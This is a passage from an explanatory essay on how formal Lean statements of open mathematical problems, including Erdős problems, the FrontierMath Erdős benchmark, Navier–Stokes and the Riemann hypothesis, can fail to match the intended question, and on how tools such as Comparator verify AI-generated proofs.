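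Aristotle had therefore solved a question that Erdős asked, at least in print. The proved statement was not a mistranslation, though the result was a smaller achievement than some of the publicity implied.

### Problem 728: a question that was trivial as written

Problem 728 concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. The first Lean version had positive constants ε and C, required a and b to be larger than εn, and asked whether the gap could exceed C log n:

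`a + b > n + C * Real.log n`

If ε is less than 1, one can take a = b = n. The gap is then n, and both products equal n! · n!, so the first divides the second. For any C, the gap is greater than C log n when n is large enough. Larger values of ε have easy solutions too. The Lean version matched the published wording, but nobody would pose such an easy question as a research problem.

The correction considers only small ε and adds an upper limit, with C′ larger than C:

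`a + b > n + C * log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n`

The gap now has to be close to a chosen multiple of log n. This excludes the easy solutions for large n, because a gap of n is far too big.

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle to produce a Lean proof of a nontrivial version of Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the proof into ordinary mathematics. The theorem shows that there are infinitely many solutions within any range of multiples of log n. It also requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, which rules out a = n.

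The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The problem is then whether the binomial coefficient "m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m". One can check this separately for each prime number p. Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, adding 11 to 11 in binary produces two carries, and "6 choose 3" is 20, which is divisible by 2 twice. The proof shows that, for any large M, some m between M and 2M produces enough carries for every relevant prime.

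Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. That description fits the proof better than the goal, because the original wording alone did not specify a worthwhile theorem, and Sothanaphan thanks eight participants in the website's discussion, including Bloom and Terence Tao.

The theorem also leaves part of the original question unanswered. Erdős and his coauthors asked how large the gap could be, but the theorem shows only that gaps of a certain size occur. Tao noticed that the same method allows gaps that grow much faster than log n. A yes-or-no statement is easier to write in Lean than "how large can this be?", but translating the question this way means choosing which gap size to state.

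### Wrong goals or unclear goals?

A critic could say that the searches in these cases met the wrong goals, and a defender could reply that they revealed goals nobody had stated clearly. Each view fits some of the cases.

The critic is right about Green's Problem 57 and the OEIS conjecture about positive numbers. In both, the correct goal existed before the search began. Green knew he meant complex-valued functions, and the encyclopedia entry excluded zero. Asking Green or rereading the entry could have prevented the errors. The proofs helped people notice the mistakes, but the mistakes weren't discoveries about the problems.

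The defender has a better case with Problems 728 and 741, because mathematicians had read the wording without settling what it meant. Bloom had already done much of the work of settling meanings, choosing the most sensible version when Erdős had been ambiguous (Quanta Magazine, 2026), but the ambiguity in "density" came to light only after a proof had relied on one meaning. The proof for Problem 741 corrected the record and showed that the answer depends on which meaning is chosen.

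Erdős published two precise versions of Problem 124, so it fits neither description well. People disagree about which version should count as the problem, and translating the easier one into Lean, however carefully, would not have settled that.

But the defender's view has a weakness, because people who may change a goal after seeing the proof could keep rejecting readings that turn out to be easy, or favor one that the system can prove. In both density problems, AlphaProof Nexus settled the amended reading, while another reading remains open. For Problem 741, it is reassuring that Bloom gave his opinion about upper density before the system proved that version. Epoch AI's benchmark goes further by fixing its statements before any model starts work.

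Joseph Myers argued in the thread Nguyễn had opened that these cases make it hard to divide problems simply into solved and unsolved. Sometimes the literal statement is much easier than intended, but a new version can keep the idea and remove the shortcut. In the discussion of Adamczewski's results, D. S. McNeil suggested that a benchmark could have a third category, besides "proved" and "disproved", for cases in which an AI recognizes that the formal statement differs from the original. The zero counterexample would have fit this category, but the first proofs about density would have been harder to place because the original sentence allowed the reading they used.

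## FrontierMath Erdős: keeping the stated goal fixed during the search

In the density problems, people amended the formal goal after seeing a proof. FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom built for Epoch AI, prevents this by fixing 68 Lean statements in advance. To solve one, a model must prove either the statement or its negation.

All 68 conjectures were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 unsolved problems on his website. He included a problem only if a human solution would have been worth a paper in a high-level journal. He had previously criticized using the whole website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and had straightforward solutions.

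Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can use Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, none published after 2022, but has no internet access.

In earlier benchmarks of open problems, a solution is an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that a specially written program can check. Most open problems don't have this form, and each checking program is another formal goal that someone can get wrong. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from its own collection of this kind because their checking programs did not identify correct solutions reliably enough. The same Lean checker works for all 68 conjectures, so people have to write only the statements.

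### From two solutions to seventeen

In the first run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra proved Problem 126 for $247. The problem concerns the primes that divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of n natural numbers. For example, the set 1, 2, 3 has the sums 3, 4 and 5, which give the primes 2, 3 and 5. The conjecture is that the smallest possible number of primes grows faster than any multiple of log n. Astra solved the problem in all four of its attempts, three of them outside the benchmark run, using three different arguments. The strongest argument shows that the number of primes is at least a constant multiple of √n.

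Astra disproved Problem 74 at a cost of $218. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be colored with two colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Erdős and two colleagues asked about graphs in which every part with n vertices can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) edges. They suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colors, however slowly f grows. Astra proved that for some f that grows without limit, three colors are always enough. The Lean theorem establishes only that such an f exists, because the goal required nothing more. Bloom's reading of the argument suggests that it works when f(n) is about log n / log log n.

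Astra also disproved Problem 1 during this run, but it spent $405, so the result didn't count. In further attempts with larger budgets, it proved Problems 548 and 571, which brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. That figure includes solutions by anyone, on any budget, so it isn't comparable to Astra's 3%. OpenAI released many of the 17 solutions on October 6, along with others by an unreleased model that solved at least 372 long-standing problems.

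The scores may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money while writing it in Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane, took 18 pages on paper and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines were needed to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

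A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open one, such as the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Mathematicians would often regard such a proof as the definitive result on a problem, so the benchmark's goal is somewhat too demanding as a test of mathematical ability.

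### Where the 68 statements came from

*Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the statements. When it had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Epoch AI used an AI system to translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

Few people know better than Bloom what these problems mean, but a reviewer also has to notice how Lean's library defines each term. Of the 291 corrections in *Formal Conjectures*, 103 fixed mistakes about such definitions. Epoch AI describes the 18 statements as fairly simple and says they passed an initial review. It also says its staff are not Lean experts, errors may remain, and it is looking for more expert reviewers.

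Bloom also had to decide how to interpret some of the problems. Problem 138, on van der Waerden numbers, contains several questions, and AlphaProof Nexus had settled one of the easier ones. The benchmark uses the question of whether the kth root of the kth van der Waerden number grows without limit. In such cases, Bloom chose the question that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest. Other mathematicians might choose differently, but he chose before any model had attempted the benchmark, so he could not have favored a version that a model had just proved.

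One problem, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, didn't fit the prove-or-disprove format because its answer is a number. That number is the fewest colors that can color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians know that it is 5, 6 or 7. A statement with a blank for the answer would have reopened the loopholes that AlphaProof's developers had to guard against, so the benchmark has three separate conjectures, one for each value. Proving any of them would disprove the other two.

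Small differences between statements of a problem can survive even careful work. Problem 548 says that a graph with enough edges contains every tree (a connected graph without cycles) of a given size. The threshold for "enough" differs slightly between the benchmark's informal description and Bloom's later summary of the proof. When the graph and the tree both have three vertices, the threshold is at least 2.5 edges in the description, which in practice means three, and more than 1.5 in Bloom's summary, which means two are enough. The description is therefore a little too weak, but this did no harm because Astra's argument also covers the stronger version.

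### What Comparator checks

Once Epoch AI has fixed a statement, it uses Comparator to make sure that a submitted proof is for that statement. Lean's developers originally built the tool for AI mathematics competitions. It compares the submitted file with a trusted one that contains the theorem without a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, it accepts the submission only if four conditions hold:

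1. The submitted theorem makes exactly the same statement as the trusted one.
2. Every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, and so is every definition beneath those.
3. The proof uses only permitted axioms. FrontierMath Erdős permits Lean's three standard ones, and because Lean treats "sorry" as an additional axiom, an unfinished proof fails.
4. The kernel accepts the submission when it checks everything afresh.

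The definitions matter as much as the theorem because its meaning depends on them. Seven of the benchmark's problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 5} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} does not because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Problem 39 asks for an infinite Sidon set that is nearly as dense as possible. For every ε > 0, the number of its elements up to N must be at least some constant multiple of N^(1/2 − ε).

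Suppose a submitted file defined a Sidon set without the condition on sums. The text of its theorem would match the trusted one exactly, but the set of all natural numbers would satisfy it. A person comparing only the two theorem statements would miss the change, but Comparator would reject the file.

Epoch AI also checks the proof outside the model's workspace. The model can change anything in that workspace, including its copies of the statement and Mathlib, but only the text of its proof leaves the workspace. Comparator then checks that text with an untouched copy of Lean.

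None of this corrects a bad definition in the trusted file. *Formal Conjectures* once defined polynomials with odd coefficients in a way that no polynomial could satisfy. If that definition had been in a trusted file, Comparator would have required every submission to use it.

### What remains trusted

According to Adamczewski and Bloom, users of the benchmark still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator, and the sandbox that isolates the submitted code. The Lean Language Reference adds the soundness of Lean's logic and the trusted file to this list.

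The software can fail. Lean's developers say that in July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass, and that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

For proofs that might be deliberately misleading, the Lean manual now recommends a setting that makes Comparator use several independently written kernels. Lean comes with five, and a false proof would have to get past every kernel in use, so an undetected bug is much less dangerous. The setting doesn't catch a mistake in the trusted file, because all the kernels check the same statement.

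Lean's software gets more testing than the 68 statements do. Everyone who uses Lean relies on the same few programs, so fixing a bug found in one project helps all the others. Each statement needs its own review, and few people may ever read it closely.

### Was it proved, and was it the right statement?

A benchmark result can therefore fail because the checker accepts an invalid proof or because the proof is valid for a statement that nobody intended.

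Invalid proofs have passed Lean in only a few documented cases. An older bug let through at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and the Collatz disproof is another case. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a second kernel bug, which the developers fixed in July 2026 and which did not affect Comparator. By comparison, Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026) counts 318 Erdős problems with solutions recorded in Lean by October 17. The doubts about Problems 124, 125, 728 and 741 all concerned the question rather than the kernel.

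Unintended statements are much more common. The audit of *Formal Conjectures* found 14 in a random sample of 100, and several AI results have depended on such statements.

| Results | Invalid proofs known | Unintended statements known |
|---|---|---|
| First proofs by AlphaProof Nexus of nine Erdős statements | 0 | 2 |
| 147 OEIS conjectures settled by a general-purpose model | 0 | At least 2 |
| Five FrontierMath Erdős conjectures solved by GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 |

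This limited evidence suggests that the statement is the weaker part. The zeros mean only that nobody has reported a problem, and the counts in both columns depend on how hard people looked. Readers found the two OEIS mistakes within six hours, so a longer search might have found more. Five correct results would also be compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. A kernel bug may stay hidden until a person or model has a reason to exploit it, so a low rate among past proofs does not guarantee a low rate for a stronger prover under more pressure to succeed.

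OpenAI's October release offers limited evidence of what happens without a proof checker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. Three is a small number, and authors also withdraw papers for reasons other than a false proof, but the withdrawals fit the view that Lean removes most of the risk of an incorrect proof.

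The statements in FrontierMath Erdős are probably more faithful than those in the audited sample, because the problems are well known and have had more attention than most, and Bloom chose each version himself. At the sample's error rate, about seven of the 50 statements from *Formal Conjectures* would be unfaithful. Problem 128, which had needed four separate corrections, is in the benchmark with the word "induced" restored to its description.

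The failed searches are also mildly reassuring. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, it attempted 56 at least twice, for a total of 172 attempts. It would almost certainly have solved any statement with a tiny counterexample or a one-line proof. The five solutions it did find cost between $47 and $1,384 each, far above the dollar or so that Adamczewski considers a warning sign for a difficult conjecture. Bloom then worked through the five arguments and wrote informal explanations, which gave him another chance to notice if one answered the wrong question.

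Half of the mistakes in the audit left the conjecture at least as hard as the original, and neither sign would reveal a mistake of that kind. If the benchmark contains any, Comparator will check every model's proof against the wrong goal until a reader compares the Lean statement with the original problem.

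## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: checking what was proved

Some famous problems get far more attention than benchmark statements, which few people may ever read closely. When AI systems helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in late 2026, mathematicians had long agreed on how to state each problem, and Lean users had already published formal statements of both. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

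### Four ways to solve the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation applies Newton's law of motion to each small piece of fluid, and the second says that the fluid can't be compressed. The problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Clay's official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four claims, and a proof of any one of them would count as a solution.

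| Claim | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Space in which the flow repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Allowed | For some smooth start and smooth force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| D | Space in which the flow repeats in every direction | Allowed | The same as C |

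A and C could both be true, although they look like opposites. Disproving A requires a breakdown with no force, which would also prove C because a force of zero counts as smooth. But a breakdown that needs a force would prove C and leave A open. B and D are related in the same way.

In September 2026, OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes as a forced version of the problem. The proof matched a Lean statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published. A team that writes its own statement can unintentionally change it to fit what its proof covers. Using an earlier statement rules this out, as long as the proof matches that version and not a later edit. Early publication also gives other people time to find mistakes in the statement, although the audit of *Formal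 Conjectures* shows that they don't find them all.

A translator could easily make such a mistake here. Suppose a Lean version of C omitted the requirement that the force f be smooth. If u and p are smooth, every other term in the first equation is smooth, so f must be smooth too. A force with a sudden jump therefore can't produce a smooth flow, which would be enough to prove the faulty version.

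In the repeating case, the statement also has to specify whether the pressure repeats. If it doesn't have to, a fluid at rest can start to move as a whole with no external force. For example, the equations hold with f = 0 when every point has the same velocity g(t) and the pressure is −g′(t) · x, which grows steadily in one direction. Allowing such flows makes B easier to prove, because more flows count as solutions, and D harder, because a proof has to rule them all out.

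### Why mathematicians still wanted the unforced case

If the force can be chosen, one can start with a flow that breaks down and use the first equation to calculate the force that would produce it. The hard part is finding a flow for which that force stays smooth even at the moment of breakdown. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) discusses recent results of this kind for related fluid equations. But a breakdown under a specially designed force doesn't show whether a fluid can break down when no outside force acts on it.

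On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a breakdown can happen without a force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this solution stronger than OpenAI's. It is stronger in the strict logical sense, because a breakdown without a force also counts as one with a force allowed. It also disproves statement A if the breakdown happens in all of space, or statement B if it happens in the repeating version.

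None of this makes the September goal a mistranslation. Clay had offered the prize for a proof of C or D since 2000, and proving C leaves the unforced question open, however accurately C is translated into Lean. Green's Problem 57 was different because Green had meant to ask another question.

### One line of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1 is the sum

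ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The series doesn't define the function for other values of s, but the function can be extended in exactly one way to every complex number except 1 while remaining differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part ½. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

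Mathlib's definition of `RiemannHypothesis`, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces, is a single line with five parts:

| Part of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1), |
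| `s ≠ 1` | and s isn't 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The line avoids several of Lean's pitfalls. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because someone forgot that a, b and c can all be 0. Lean also doesn't round down the 1 / 2 at the end of the line, because the real part of s is a real number.

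The condition that s isn't 1 is there because a Lean function has to return a value even at 1, where the zeta function is undefined. If Mathlib returned 0, as it does for division by zero, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part and the formal statement would be false. Mathlib's formula happens to give about −0.98 at this point, so the condition isn't strictly needed, but including it means the reader doesn't have to check that value.

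That leaves `riemannZeta`, the only part of the line whose meaning depends on a long definition. Defining it as the sum of the series would make the hypothesis false, because Mathlib's infinite sum returns 0 when a series doesn't converge in the required sense. The function would then be zero at s = ¼, for instance.

Mathlib uses a more technical construction of the zeta function. It also proves that the function equals the series when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. A reader can check these two theorems and skip the details of the construction. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so the theorems completely confirm the definition. The tests for the OEIS sequences were much weaker, because they covered only the first few terms.

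*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that the statement comes from, so the statement was public by 2025 at the latest. The project also produced a Lean proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which says that an evenly spaced sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. Proving a known theorem with new definitions is a good way to test them.

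*Introduction to Formalization*, the page of a student research project at Rutgers, gives another formal version of the hypothesis, using the Dirichlet eta function, whose series has alternating signs. Eta and zeta have the same zeros where the real part is strictly between 0 and 1, but seeing this takes some mathematics. Mathlib's version is easier to check because it is closer to the usual wording.

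### Matching 17 million lines to one

On the day of the Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The final theorem, `riemannHypothesis`, was presented as a proof of `RiemannHypothesis`. As in FrontierMath Erdős, a matching name was not enough to show that the intended statement had been proved, because the files could have contained altered definitions.

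The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical.

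Several kernels accepted the proof itself. Two of the newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. This reduces the risk of a flaw in Lean's own logic, which running more ordinary kernels would not do.

Hindustan Times had expected the review of the theorem and its proof to take weeks, but the communities certified the result the next day. The programs needed hours of computing time, but nobody had to work out what the theorem should say, because experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That fairly describes the risk of an error in the proof, but the earlier vetting is the reason to believe that the theorem answers Riemann's question.

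People found mistakes in the goals of some Erdős problems by reading the proofs, but they could not have relied on that here. Alpöge said that a machine-generated version of the proof in ordinary mathematics ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists the results from most to least "digested", with the Riemann result last. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives a 265-page guide to the argument, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

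On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the new proof and that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones. Nobody therefore had to review the statements again, even though the proof was almost unrecognizable.

### Four statements with less history

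Both versions also prove four other theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble zeta, but each term of the series is multiplied by a number from a repeating pattern called a Dirichlet character. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives the series 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ and so on.

Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, but *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that a file in Alpöge's release defines the other four statements. They therefore needed a fresh reading. The generalized hypothesis says that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½, and the word "strictly" is essential. The pattern 1, 0 keeps only the odd terms of the zeta series, which gives

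1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

The factor in brackets is zero at s = 0 and at about 9.06i, 18.13i and so on, all of which have real part 0. A statement that included real part 0 would be false, even though it differs from the correct one by a single symbol.

Sutherland notes that "GRH" here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, whereas many mathematicians use it for a much larger class of functions. The theorem matches the narrower meaning, so the risk is that people will describe it as covering the larger class. Rubinstein published all five statements and explained why each expresses the intended claim. This was manageable because the statements are short and the file used to check them imports only Mathlib.

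### The Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps that turn several complex numbers into the same number of outputs. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one. A counterexample now shows that the conjecture is false, and people confirmed the counterexample against an earlier Lean statement of the conjecture.

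A counterexample of this kind is easy to understand, even if it was hard to find. It takes a calculation of the determinant and two different inputs with the same output, which show that the map has no inverse. The statement still has to specify the number system, because a Lean version that allowed every number system would have a trivial counterexample. In arithmetic modulo 2, the polynomial x − x² has derivative 1 − 2x, which equals 1 everywhere, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0.

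The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can be given a complex structure, which means covering it with patches of complex coordinates that fit together smoothly. Its solution was also checked in Lean against an earlier statement. The definitions need more care here because the statement has to keep the sphere's shape as well as its points. The sphere has as many points as three-dimensional complex space, so a translator who treated it as a bare set of points could copy the structure across and get an immediate "yes".

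### What a new goal would lack

Several things helped make the Riemann hypothesis a safe goal. Mathematicians had worked on it for more than 160 years, so they knew which details matter. The Lean statement fits on one line and uses definitions that other theorems had already tested. Dozens of people compiled the proof within a day, and any of them could read the statement.

Even a famous problem can lack some of these. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, is decades old and has many expert readers. But Mathlib doesn't yet define all the concepts the conjecture uses, and according to Xena, a Lean statement proposed in November 2026 needed more than 10,000 lines of new code. A mistake in any definition the statement relies on could turn it into a different conjecture.

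The classification of finite simple groups has a similar problem, although its Lean proof is already finished. The theorem says that every finite simple group, a basic building block of finite groups, belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom Math proved it using an AI-generated library. About 5,600 lines of that library contain the definitions behind the statement. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

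According to the post, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The proof does rule out some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But a definition that let in extra groups would only weaken the theorem, and the system could still prove it.

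Definitions can improve, but this takes time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), seven experts on formal mathematics, including Avigad and Buzzard, object to calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They welcome a large effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. Their concern applies to goals because a mistake in a definition carries over to every later statement that uses it.

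A new theorem often has no earlier statement, because the same team or AI system writes the theorem, its Lean version and the proof. Of about 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume it did.

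Private goals are often short and can use mature definitions. The shopkeeper's goal from earlier, that the stock covers the promises, is just "b ≤ a", which is much simpler than the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody has spent years finding out which cases matter for it, such as whether damaged items count as stock, and perhaps only one person will read the formal version before a program acts on it.

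A developer can make up for part of this by writing test cases, settling the statement before the search and asking several people or models to review it. But reviewers need something to compare the statement with. The readers who found the false OEIS disproofs could look up the original entries. A private goal may exist only in one person's mind, so a reviewer who wants to know whether damaged items count would have to ask that person.
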